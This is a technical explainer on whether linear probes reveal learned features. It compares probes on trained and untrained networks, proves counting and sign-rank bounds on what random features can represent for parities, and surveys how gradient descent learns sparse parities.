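# Functions that random features cannot efficiently represent, and whether they make good probe targets

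## Linear probes, random features and learned features

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some label, leaving the network unchanged. Interpretability researchers use probes to find out what information a network's hidden layers contain, such as the position of an object in an image. A probe can often predict the same label about as well from a network with random weights, so a good score does not by itself show that the network learned to represent the label, although researchers usually infer this. Learning theorists have proved that a linear readout of random features cannot represent some functions at any realistic size, and these results suggest a stricter probe test.

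A high probe score can be mistaken for evidence that a network learned a feature in training. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed SynFlowNet, a generative flow network (GFlowNet) that builds molecules step by step and learns to favour those with a high reward. The reward was drug-likeness, a standard score that chemistry software computes from properties such as size and polarity. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, they took a high probe score to mean that the embedding space was "chemically grounded and not random". For a revision in August 2026, they tested this by building the identical graph transformer, with 2.9 million parameters, and leaving its weights at their random starting values. They passed the same 32,054 molecules through it and fitted the same linear probes. For drug-likeness, the probe's R² (the share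 of the label's variance that it accounts for) was 0.581 on the untrained network and 0.586 on the trained one.

Results for the other properties were similar. Training added at most 0.036, for molecular flexibility, and on molecular size the untrained network was slightly ahead. The probes had not simply memorised the data, since their performance fell to chance with random labels. A S and colleagues concluded that decodability here "reflects the graph architecture and input representation, not learned structure". They also pointed out that training had clearly changed the network, because only the trained network can generate high-reward molecules that a chemist could make. The probes did not detect that change. The control used only one random draw of the network's weights, so the reported spread of ±0.016 measures variation between probe runs, not between untrained networks. With a gap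 of 0.005, this probably matters little.

### How much an untrained network already supplies

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which takes one weighted sum of the activations per class and turns the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, and no gradient flows back into the network, so the probe doesn't change the layer it measures. The training problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima, and the score is a fair measure of what a linear readout can get from the layer.

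In their first example, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers even though none of them had been trained. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A label counts as decodable from a layer if a linear probe predicts it on held-out inputs better than a stated baseline. The most important baseline here is the same kind of probe trained on a network with the same architecture but random weights. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) reviews studies with such baselines and advises interpreting the scores of learned features relative to them. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) add that a claim that a label is decodable has a definite meaning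 only for a specific model, layer, label and distribution of inputs.

The untrained baseline's share of probe accuracy varies a good deal. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) probed encoders for particle-detector data in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*. On one three-way classification of decay events, a linear probe on an untrained PointNet-style encoder (which processes each point of a track separately and then pools the results) got 99.8% right, compared with 99.99% after training. In all 16 linear-probe comparisons, the random encoder's gain over always guessing the most common class was larger than the further gain from training.

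That count uses macro-F1, which averages scores over classes, so always guessing one class scores badly. The results are less uniform in plain accuracy. When the task was to tell three-track events from four-track ones, the untrained PointNet gave 87.2%, while an untrained ResNet, a convolutional network, gave 52.1%, and guessing the most common class gave 51.7%. "Random weights" is therefore not a single baseline, because accuracy depends heavily on the network's architecture.

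Training also sometimes gives a clear advantage. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) note that a rich enough set of random features makes any sufficiently smooth label decodable, and test whether this happens at ordinary sizes. They probed DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, for the positions of people and animals in synthetic scenes. The trained network gave an average R² of 0.88. The same network with random weights gave 0.41 for people and 0.17 for the animals, which were smaller. Part of the gap was an artefact of the probe's fixed penalty on large weights, which affected the random features more. Tuning the penalty raised the untrained network's overall R² to 0.66, but it remained well behind the trained network on the animals.

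An older study of sentence encoders, *No Training Required* (2019), similarly found that random encoders made a strong baseline and that trained encoders outperformed them on some of the more intricate semantic probing tasks. Evidently a probe can decode some labels using only what the architecture provides, while others require training. It would help to know which labels require training before fitting any probe, and that requires a closer look at what an untrained network computes.

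### Random features, lazy training and feature learning

Take a network with one hidden layer of r units. Its output is

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + uᵣσ(wᵣ·x + bᵣ),

where x is the input, σ is an activation function such as ReLU, the wᵢ and bᵢ are the hidden weights and the uᵢ are the output weights. Now draw the hidden weights at random and leave them alone. Each hidden unit is then a fixed function of the input, and the network's output is a weighted sum of r such functions. Training what remains of the network means choosing u₁ to uᵣ. Fitting a linear probe on the hidden layer of an untrained network also means choosing u₁ to uᵣ (and perhaps a constant). If the loss is the same, the two are the same problem with the same solution.

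Random features are drawn from some distribution without reference to the function to be learned. Fixed features is the broader term for any feature map chosen without seeing the target, whether at random or by design. A random feature can be a single unit or an output of a deep network with random weights. The probe on the untrained GFlowNet was therefore a linear readout of 256 random features, one for each dimension of its embedding. So if no weighted sum of r random features of a given kind can approximate some function, no linear probe on an untrained layer of that kind and width r can either.

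The same limits apply to some networks that train all their weights. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) survey several proofs that very wide networks can learn, and show that the proofs work because the hidden weights hardly move. In the case they prove in full, the weights move so little because, for a network with r hidden neurons, the output weights start at around 1/r each or smaller, the learning rate is proportional to 1/r, and the number of training steps does not depend on r.

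The gradient on an output weight is proportional to its unit's activation, which does not shrink as r grows, so each output weight moves by order 1/r over the whole run. Together, the r output weights can change the output by order 1, which is enough to fit a target. The gradient on a hidden weight has an extra factor uᵢ, which is about 1/r, so a hidden weight moves only by order 1/r². Each unit enters the output through a weight of about 1/r, so the hidden-weight movements across all r units change the output by only order 1/r². In a wide enough network this change becomes negligible, and training amounts to fitting output weights over random features.

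Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the network behaves throughout like its linearization, the first-order approximation to it around the initial weights. They argue that the scale of the output, rather than width as such, causes this. If the output of almost any model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α over a fixed training time. For a two-layer network with r hidden units, dividing the sum over those units by √r makes training lazy as r grows, whereas dividing by r leaves the units free to move.

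When small changes in the hidden weights affect the output, the linearized network is still a linear model over random features, but its features include derivatives as well as activations. With ReLU units, the derivatives are the input coordinates, each switched on or off according to the initial sign of wᵢ·x. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) treats the accuracy of a lazy network and of a probe on its last layer as the same. That is exact when only the output weights change; otherwise the lazy network can use somewhat more features than the probe. The features don't depend on the target in either case.

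Feature learning is training that changes the hidden units in a way that depends on the target. *Lecture notes* (2026), which covers the theory of training with and without feature learning, distinguishes the two in the same way. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that feature learning can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs when its initial features suit the task poorly.

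Practical networks seem to rely on feature learning. When Chizat and colleagues pushed standard convolutional image classifiers into the lazy regime, the classifiers performed no better than some classical linear methods. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) compares three ways of training two-layer networks. Ordinary training of both layers gave the lowest error, followed by freezing the hidden layer after one giant gradient step, and then by freezing it at its random start.

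### Parities, and XOR worked by hand

To say exactly which functions random features miss, theorists often take the input to be a string of d bits, each written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. With this notation, the product of several bits is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. This product is called a parity, and a k-parity is the product of k bits chosen from the d.

Parities are the building blocks of everything else. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a set of lecture notes, proves that every real-valued function of d bits is a weighted sum of parities, in exactly one way. There are 2ᵈ parities, counting the constant 1 as the parity of no bits. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

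½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The degree of a term is the number of bits multiplied in it, so three-bit majority has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3. If all inputs are equally likely, any two different parities are uncorrelated, and the weight on a parity is the average of the function times that parity. For a function with values ±1, the squared weights add up to 1. Majority has three quarters of its squared weight on degree 1 and a quarter on degree 3.

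A linear regression on the three bits explains 75% of the variance in their majority vote. The sign of the same weighted sum is the majority vote, though, so as a classifier it gets every input right.

The smallest parity that defeats a linear readout is the 2-parity, better known as XOR, which depends only on whether two bits agree. As a polynomial it is the single product x₁x₂, as *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) writes it. There are only four inputs to check:

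| x₁ | x₂ | XOR = x₁x₂ | x₁ · XOR | x₂ · XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Each of the last three columns adds up to zero, so XOR is balanced and correlates with neither bit. Every linear function a + bx₁ + cx₂ therefore has zero correlation with XOR, and a probe that minimises squared error or cross-entropy on these four inputs can do no better than setting all its weights to zero. A hand-picked threshold can still get three of the four inputs right, for instance by answering +1 only when both bits are +1, but no threshold gets all four. If the probe is also given the product x₁x₂ as a feature, it can compute XOR exactly by putting weight 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest.

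An untrained network can supply that feature. On these inputs, x₁x₂ equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1. Since there are only four inputs, any four features in general position can express every function of them. A probe can therefore easily compute XOR on two known bits from a modest random layer, although this is hard from the raw input.

The difficulty grows with the number of bits. There are more than ten billion 10-parities of 50 bits, and features chosen in advance would have to work for whichever one is the target. Lower bounds in learning theory make this precise, with conditions on the size of the features and weights.

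### Probing for what random features cannot supply

This suggests picking a label that random features of the network's size provably cannot represent, instead of picking an interesting label and then measuring how much of the score random weights account for. The untrained baseline would then be at chance for a known reason, and not just because one random draw happened to do poorly. If a probe on the trained network succeeded, its success would have to come from changes that training made to the hidden units. The score of 0.581 shows that drug-likeness could not be such a label.

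The proposal first requires a label that is hard for random features at the layer's actual width and on the actual distribution of inputs. The theorems mostly concern very large d and evenly distributed bits, and few of the labels that interpretability researchers care about resemble a parity of ten random bits. A trained network must also be able to learn the label. Otherwise the probe will fail on every network, and the test won't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

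If a linear probe succeeds, training might have built a representation of the probed label, or it might have changed the features for some other purpose in a way that happens to make the label decodable. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use. A linear probe tests only the first, because a label can be perfectly decodable from a layer and play no part in the network's later computation.

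## What it means for fixed features to be unable to represent a function

A linear probe can compute any function of d bits if its features are all 2ᵈ parities, and these features can be chosen without knowing the function. Theorems about what fixed features cannot efficiently represent are therefore about how many features a readout needs, how large its weights must be, and how many labelled examples it takes to find those weights. A layer can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it may have enough features for an accurate readout even though no dataset of realistic size would be enough to find the weights.

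### Features, weights and examples

Dimension complexity counts features. It is a property of a class of functions, such as all k-parities of d bits. Write φ(x) for the list of N features at input x, and w · φ(x) for their weighted sum with weights w. The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest N for which some choice of φ gives every function h in the class a set of weights with

sign(w · φ(x)) = h(x) for every input x.

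The weights can differ from one function to the next, but the features must be the same for the whole class. Complexity theorists call the same number the sign-rank.

Margin complexity measures how large the readout weights must be when the number of features is unlimited. The feature vector of every input may have length at most 1, and the probe's output must be at least 1 for positive inputs and at most −1 for negative ones. The margin complexity of a class is the smallest R for which weight vectors of length at most R can represent every function in the class. For the k-parities, we can use all of them as features. There are C(d,k) of these, the number of ways to choose k bits from d, so each feature must be divided by √C(d,k) to keep the feature vector at length 1. A readout weight of √C(d,k) then restores the output to size 1, so the margin complexity is at most √C(d,k), or about 402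 for the 3-parities of 100 bits.

Both definitions require the right answer on every input, whereas a probe is allowed some error. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, therefore introduced versions that tolerate an average loss of ε and allow the features to be random. The same distribution over feature maps must be used for every function in the class, and for each function the loss of the best readout, averaged over draws of the features, must be at most ε. The random weights of an untrained network define one such distribution over feature maps. For one class that they construct, the relaxation cuts the number of features needed from nearly exponential in d to polynomial.

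A class that can be represented with small weights can also be represented with few features. If its approximate margin complexity is R, a random projection shows that about R² random features suffice, times a factor that depends on the extra error allowed. The converse fails, because a few features may suffice only if the weights are enormous. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives an example with parities. It measures a layer by its effective width, the number of dimensions that capture all its units to within a small tolerance. This can be far below the number of units, since many units may be near-duplicates. If the features don't depend on the target and the effective width is far smaller than the number of training examples, m, a readout can fit the training labels exactly only by amplifying the small differences outside those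 dimensions. This requires weights whose absolute values add up to at least order m√d.

Kamath and colleagues proved that, however many features a probe has, learning needs at least as many labelled examples as the approximate dimension complexity for the given input distribution. If training penalises the squared size of the weights, as ridge regression does, the fitted weight vector is a combination of the m training examples' feature vectors, because any component at right angles to them would add to the penalty without changing any training prediction. So the probe's output is a weighted sum of m functions, each measuring how similar a new input is to one training input. These functions depend on the training inputs but not on their labels, which makes them m fixed features. If m examples are enough to learn every function in the class, m must therefore be at least the dimension complexity.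 Conversely, a number of examples of order 1/ε² times the dimension complexity at loss ε/2 is enough.

### Counting the variance

Under squared loss, parities require about as many random features as any class of functions can. Kamath and colleagues define the loss as half the squared difference between output and label, so always answering zero gives a loss of ½. They prove that when all inputs are equally likely, approximating every parity of d bits to a loss of ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)2ᵈ random features. For d = 50 and a loss of 0.05, which corresponds to an R² of 0.9, the bound is about 10¹⁵ features. The theorem puts no condition on the weights, and they used the same method to remove such a condition from Yehudai and Shamir's bound for single neurons.

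Their proof uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of correlations. For parities, a simpler counting argument gives the same answer separately for each k.

Take any N features. Their weighted sums form a space of at most N dimensions, and one can pick functions e₁, e₂, … that span it and are orthonormal, meaning that each has a mean square of 1 and any two have an average product of zero. There are at most N of them. Let χ be a k-parity and let E stand for the average over all inputs. The best weighted sum for predicting χ is its projection onto the space, and the share of variance that it explains is

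R²(χ) = (E[χe₁])² + (E[χe₂])² + …

Now fix e₁ and add up its term over all the k-parities. Since different parities are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the k-parities are orthonormal too. The sum of (E[χe₁])² over all of them is therefore the part of e₁'s mean square that lies on k-parities, which cannot exceed 1. The same goes for e₂ and the rest. Added over all k-parities, the R² values come to at most N, so

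average R² over the k-parities ≤ N / C(d,k).

An intercept doesn't help, because a constant is uncorrelated with every k-parity. Over all 2ᵈ parities, instead of just the k-parities, the average R² is at most N/2ᵈ. A loss of ε means an R² of 1 − 2ε, so N must be at least (1 − 2ε)2ᵈ, which is the theorem. With random features, the inequality holds for every draw, and therefore on average.

The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the features. If the features are N of the k-parities, those N parities have an R² of 1 and the others have 0, so the average is exactly N/C(d,k).

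The table gives the bound for 5,120 features, which is the width of the hidden layers in the language model Llama-2-13B.

| Bits (d) | Parity size (k) | Number of k-parities | Highest possible average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4,845 | no limit |
| 20 | 5 | 15,504 | 33% |
| 20 | 10 | 184,756 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 4,950 | no limit |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 4 | 3,921,225 | 0.13% |

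A layer of this width could in principle represent the XOR of every pair among 100 bits, but at most a small fraction of the average 3-parity. Raising the ceiling for 4-parities of 100 bits to 50% would take about two million features. With 20 bits, though, the bound doesn't rule out any 4-parities, so the number of bits matters as much as the size of the parity.

Real layers probably do worse than these ceilings, because dimensions used for simple functions are not available for complicated ones. A constant, the 100 single bits and the 4,950 pairs together take up 5,051 dimensions. A layer of 5,120 features that covered all of these would have 69 dimensions left, enough to represent at most 0.04% of the average 3-parity.

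The number of labelled examples sets a limit of the same form. With a squared penalty and m examples, the probe has m functions to combine, so m takes the place of N. Ten thousand labels allow an average R² of at most 0.26% on the 4-parities of 100 bits, even for an infinitely wide layer. This limit on m depends on the squared penalty. Kamath and colleagues point out that a probe with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights can learn any finite class well from a feature map with one feature per function. That map would need 3.9 million features for these 4-parities, so the limit on N still applies.

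All of these ceilings are for new inputs. On its own training set, a probe with 5,120 features can usually fit 5,120 arbitrary labels.

Few families of real labels are exactly uncorrelated, but the general form of the theorem also covers correlated labels. Take t labels with mean square 1, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of their average pairwise products. If the labels are uncorrelated, λ is 1. The average R² is at most 1 − λ + λN/t. For example, if every pair of labels has a correlation of ½, then λ is ½ and the bound never falls below 50%, however many labels there are. This is because one feature for the labels' common component explains half of each label.

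### One function or a whole class

The count limits an average over a class of functions, but a probe is usually fitted to one label. No single function is hard for all fixed features, because one of the features could be that function. The feature doesn't have to be exotic. Singh and colleagues note that a tanh network with a number of units proportional to k can represent the parity of k known bits, whatever the value of d. So the claim "fixed features cannot represent x₁x₂x₃x₄" is false. The theorem excludes a modest set of fixed features that works for every 4-parity.

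The requirement that the features represent every function in the class can be weakened to most functions. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) defines a dimension complexity in which the target is also random and the features may fail on a small fraction of targets, and notes that parities remain hard in this sense. If the average R² over the 4-parities of 100 bits is at most 0.13%, then at most 0.26% of them can have an R² of ½ or more. A particular label might still be among that 0.26%.

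For many random networks, symmetry closes this gap. Suppose the first layer's weights are independent draws from a single distribution. Swapping two input bits has the same effect as swapping the weights attached to them, and the swapped weights are equally likely. So x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the same expected R² as x₇x₁₉x₅₂x₈₈ or any other 4-parity. These equal values average at most N/C(d,k), so each one is within that bound. For one specific 4-parity of 100 bits, the chance that a random layer of 5,120 units gives an R² of ½ or more is at most 0.26%. The same argument applies to deeper layers, because they receive the input only through the first.

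The argument applies only if the bits are coordinates of the input and reordering them leaves the distribution of the network's random features unchanged. Order matters in a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels before distant ones. In a language model, the bits of interest are usually properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true, and we have no reason to expect that swapping two of these properties would leave the distribution unchanged.

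The bound is also uninformative when k = d, because there is only one parity of all d bits and so C(d,d) = 1. A small number of features that weight every bit equally can represent this parity. For 100 bits, 100 ReLU units are enough if each one sums the bits and subtracts a different threshold. The sum has 101 possible values, and the parity flips from each value to the next. A zigzag line through these values needs one ReLU per segment, so a probe with an intercept and weights no larger than 2 can read the parity exactly. Since C(d,k) is the same for k and d − k, the bound is as weak for the 98-parities of 100 bits as for the 2-parities, and it is strongest at k = 50. Counting targets is therefore not enough to show that very large parities are hard for a particular kind of random layer; one also has to analyze the features themselves.

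### Squared error and accuracy

Everything so far concerns R², but many probing papers report accuracy, and the two can differ sharply. For XOR, linear functions of the two bits explain none of the variance, but thresholding a suitable one gives 75% accuracy.

The same trick works for larger parities. Count how many of the k bits are −1, give one answer if the count is at most t, and give the other answer if it is higher. The parity alternates as the count goes up, so the right and wrong answers on each side nearly cancel, and what survives is a single binomial coefficient. The accuracy is ½ + C(k−1, t)/2ᵏ, with the two answers assigned the better way round. It is highest when t is in the middle:

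best accuracy = ½ + C(k−1, ⌊(k−1)/2⌋)/2ᵏ.

That gives 75% for k = 2 and k = 3, 68.75% for k = 4 and k = 5, and 62.3% for k = 10. For large k, the advantage over chance is about 0.4/√k.

Unequal weights on the bits do no better. Flipping any one of the k bits flips the parity, so a threshold rule's correlation with the parity cannot exceed the fraction of inputs on which flipping that bit changes the rule's output. Since this holds for every bit, the correlation also cannot exceed the average of the k fractions, and a majority vote has the highest average of any threshold rule. Extra bits from outside the parity don't help either, because fixing their values leaves a threshold rule on the k bits.

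So a probe that scores 70% on an XOR may have access only to the two bits separately. Training does not find this threshold on perfectly balanced data, but if one of the four combinations of the two bits is slightly rarer than the others in the training set, a least-squares fit misclassifies that combination and gets the other three right.

A strong general bound on the accuracy of random features would be useful, but Kamath and colleagues proved only a modest one, for the class of d functions that each return a single bit of the input. Predicting all d functions better than chance by a fixed margin requires a number of random features at least proportional to d. Single bits are 1-parities, so this bound also applies to the class of all parities, but it is far below 2ᵈ.

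They also explained why a stronger bound would be difficult to prove. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a cutoff and 0 otherwise. A depth-2 threshold circuit feeds the outputs of one layer of these gates into a final gate, with no restriction on the weights. Any class of functions has an evaluation function, which takes a description of a function h in the class and an input x and returns h(x). For parities, the description lists the selected bits, and the evaluation function returns the parity of those bits in x. If a small depth-2 threshold circuit computes the evaluation function, then by an earlier result of Alman and Williams, a small number of random features can classify accurately for every h in the class. So if some explicit class needed more random features than any polynomial in the length of these descriptions, depth-2 threshold circuits for its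 evaluation function would also have to be larger than any polynomial. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove such a bound for an explicit function.

In 2016, complexity theorists proved that some functions of n bits require almost n² gates. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised the exponent to just under 2.5. Both results concern functions that take a great deal of computation. For functions computable in polynomial time, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) still gives a bound of n^1.5. All of these bounds are fixed powers of n, so none of them overcomes the barrier.

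### Classifying every parity without error

Jürgen Forster proved in 2002 that if linear probes on a fixed set of features can compute every parity of d bits without any mistakes, the set must contain at least 2^(d/2) features. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem and its main tool, and for parities the rest of the proof is short.

Suppose N features suffice, so that each parity h has a weight vector w for which w · φ(x) has the same sign as h(x) on every input x. By Forster's main lemma, a linear change of coordinates followed by rescaling can give every feature vector length 1 and spread the vectors evenly, so that (u · φ(x))² averages exactly 1/N over the inputs for every direction u of length 1. These changes preserve every sign, as does rescaling each weight vector to length 1. We then average h(x)(w · φ(x)) over all inputs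 and parities.

- Every sign is right, so each term equals the absolute value of w · φ(x). That is a number between 0 and 1 and hence at least as large as its square. The average is therefore at least 1/N.
- For each parity h, let c be the average of h(x)φ(x) over the inputs. The average of h(x)(w · φ(x)) is w · c, which is at most the length of c. Because the parities are orthonormal, the squared lengths of these vectors add up to 1 over all 2ᵈ parities, so their average length is at most 2^(−d/2).

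Together these give 1/N ≤ 2^(−d/2), or N ≥ 2^(d/2), so 5,120 features cannot exactly classify all parities of 25 or more bits. Restricting the second step to k-parities gives N ≥ √C(d,k). For 100 bits, this bound rules out 5,120 features for the 5-parities but not for the 4-parities.

In a 2024 online discussion of probes for XORs of features, commenters asked whether one could map d bits into polynomially many dimensions so that a linear probe could find the XOR of any subset of them. One commenter proved that d − 1 dimensions are too few and leaned towards "no", with a good deal of uncertainty. Forster's theorem shows that the answer is no. A layer of realistic width can't make every XOR of its features linearly readable without error, although it may do so for the XORs of all pairs.

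The true number of dimensions needed is larger than Forster's bound for small d and below 2ᵈ. For two bits, three features including a constant are enough. If three of the four inputs are at the corners of a triangle and the fourth is inside it, a straight line can separate any two of them from the other two. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) describes how to combine copies of such an arrangement, which gives 3^(d/2) dimensions for parities when d is even. So the exact number needed lies between about 1.41ᵈ and 1.73ᵈ.

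The negative answer depends heavily on requiring the probe to make no errors. Bindua and colleagues show that if the probe may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, d^(O(√d·log(1/ε))) features suffice, and the same features work for any distribution of inputs. This number grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^(d/2), so an exponential lower bound is false when such errors are allowed. Their features are the products of up to about √d·log(1/ε) of the bits, written as 0 or 1. Alman and Williams also proved that a random polynomial of that degree equals the parity on any given input with probability at least 1 − ε. So for any distribution of inputs, at least one of these polynomials is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of them, and each polynomial is a weighted sum of the products. The best lower bound that Bindua and colleagues prove on the number of features grows only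 in proportion to d, so it is still open whether polynomially many features can make every parity readable at, say, 99% accuracy.

These polynomials also show how far accuracy and R² can diverge. When d is large and all inputs are equally likely, any polynomial of degree below d has zero correlation with the parity of all d bits, so its R² is zero. But one such polynomial equals the parity on 99% of inputs. Its errors on the remaining 1% cancel the correlation from the other inputs, because the output there has the wrong sign and an average size of at least 99.

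Ordinary probe training would not find this polynomial. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the probe's output times the label, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average product. If the features are uncorrelated with the label, that average product is zero for any weights, so no choice of weights gives a lower loss than setting them all to zero.

When the correlation is small but not zero, a predictor with large weights might still use it. Kamath and colleagues leave open whether a low hinge loss (the loss that support vector machines use) requires many features if the weights are unlimited. But they cite a result by Balcan, Blum and Srebro that, for k-parities, a low hinge loss requires weights of order √C(d,k), the same order as the weights in the construction that uses every k-parity as a feature.

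## Which parities trained networks can learn

A label that random features cannot efficiently represent is a useful probe target only if some network can learn it. Gradient descent can learn a parity of a few bits hidden among many, because its first step changes the weights on the relevant bits differently from the weights on the others. As the parity includes more bits, this difference becomes too small to measure, and gradient descent fails as random features do.

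### How the first gradient step finds the relevant bits

Suppose a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units receives d bits, with all inputs equally likely, and the label y is the parity of the first k bits. To keep the arithmetic simple, let d be odd and k even, with every hidden weight starting at +1 or −1 at random and the biases between −1 and 1. The units start in pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network's initial output is zero.

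Under the hinge loss, the first step of gradient descent moves a unit's weight on bit j in proportion to

u · E[y xⱼ · on(x)],

where u is the unit's output weight, E is the average over all inputs, and on(x) is 1 if the unit is active on x and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying the parity y by a relevant bit xⱼ cancels that bit, since xⱼ² = 1, and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Multiplying y by an irrelevant bit gives a parity of k + 1 bits. So the update to a relevant bit's weight depends on the unit's correlation with a (k−1)-parity, and the update to an irrelevant bit's weight depends on the unit's correlation with a (k+1)-parity.

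A unit with weights of ±1 is active when a majority vote of the bits, some of them flipped, is positive. The size of a majority vote's correlation with a parity depends only on the number of bits in the parity. By the formula for this correlation, the gradient step on a relevant bit is larger than the step on an irrelevant one by a factor of exactly (d − k)/(k − 1). For a parity of k = 4 bits out of d = 101, the two correlations are about 0.0004 and 0.000012, a factor of about 32. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022).

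If weight decay removes the initial weights in the same step, each unit depends almost entirely on the k relevant bits. About one unit in 2ᵏ started with a suitable pattern of signs on those bits and now computes a ReLU of their plain sum. Parity is a zigzag function of that sum, and such units with different biases can be combined to produce it. The width the network needs therefore depends on k but not on d, whereas representing all k-parities with fixed features takes on the order of dᵏ of them.

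The difficulty is measuring the gradient. An average over m examples has an error of about 1/√(2m) here, so a correlation of 0.0004 can be detected only with about three million examples. For the XOR of two bits out of 101, the correlation is 0.04 and about 300 examples are enough. In general, the correlation shrinks like d^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows like d^(k−1).

### Small parities in theory and experiment

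Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, avoided the weak signal by changing the inputs. In half of the examples all bits are random, and in the other half the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1. They took k to be odd, so the label in the second half equals each relevant bit. Over the whole distribution, every relevant bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, and every irrelevant bit has none. As a result, the signal in the first gradient step does not shrink as d grows.

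They proved that a two-layer network with a number of units of order k⁷, times a logarithm, learns these parities to a small error. For any N fixed features with values between −1 and 1, and readout weights of length at most B, they also proved that some k-parity leaves a hinge loss of at least

½ − √N·B/(2ᵏ√2).

The positive result holds only for k up to order d^(1/10), so even if the constant were 1, learning a 3-parity would require inputs of about 59,000 bits. The altered inputs also make the task partly easy, because a single relevant bit predicts the label 75% of the time and achieves a hinge loss of ½. An untrained baseline would therefore be well above chance.

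Networks can also learn parities of uniformly random bits. Barak and colleagues trained a variety of architectures on them and found that, on small instances, the networks learned abruptly after about d^O(k) steps. For most of this time the loss and error rate stay flat, but they showed that the weights on the relevant bits grow steadily, so training is not a random search for those bits. A network can therefore have learned a good deal about which bits matter while its accuracy is still at chance.

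Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn XOR from about d examples, times a power of log d. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once, with fresh examples at each step. The loss tends to zero as d grows, but only like a power of 1/log d. No method that treats all rotations of the input alike can learn XOR from far fewer than d examples.

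In the first phase of Glasgow's proof, the network's output is close to zero and the units develop almost independently. In many units, the component of the weight vector in a useful direction grows exponentially and dominates after a time of order log d. In the second phase, the output weights of these units grow, which makes their hidden weights grow faster. Because of this feedback, only a small fraction of the units have to learn the relevant bits.

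Kernel methods, by comparison, fit a linear readout over fixed features, often infinitely many, with a penalty on squared weights. The neural tangent kernel, which describes lazy training of a very wide network, needs about d² examples for XOR. For a general k-parity, kernels need about dᵏ. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) credits Kou and co-authors with proving that gradient descent on a two-layer network needs only about d^(k−1) when k is constant, the same rate as in the calculation above. Feature learning therefore reduces the number of examples by a factor of about d. With 50 bits and k = 4, ignoring constants, that means 125,000 examples instead of 6.25 million.

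*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compares trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 hidden units to a tangent kernel fitted to the same examples. In the table, always answering zero would give an error of 1, and each value is the median of three runs.

| Bits (d) | Parity size (k) | Training examples | Error of tangent kernel | Error of trained network |
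|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

A linear probe on the 512 trained units could explain more than 99.99% of the variance of the 4-parity of 30 bits by copying the network's output weights. Under the counting bound, 512 random features can explain at most 1.9% of the variance of the average 4-parity. A probe test would need this kind of gap between trained and random features.

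The networks also succeeded with fewer than the 27,000 examples given by the rate d^(k−1) for 30 bits and k = 4. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the rate leaves out constants and Ganguli and Constantinescu trained on the same examples many times. They also state, citing Glasgow, that a two-layer network provably learns any k-parity from poly(d)·2^O(k) examples, but Glasgow's theorem covers only k = 2.

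### Staircases

Parities are slow to learn because no smaller group of their bits tells the network anything about the label. Adding lower-degree terms to the target removes this obstacle. Compare

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the gradient on a unit's first weight is the unit's correlation with x₂x₃. If the unit has small random weights on all d bits, this correlation is of order 1/d.

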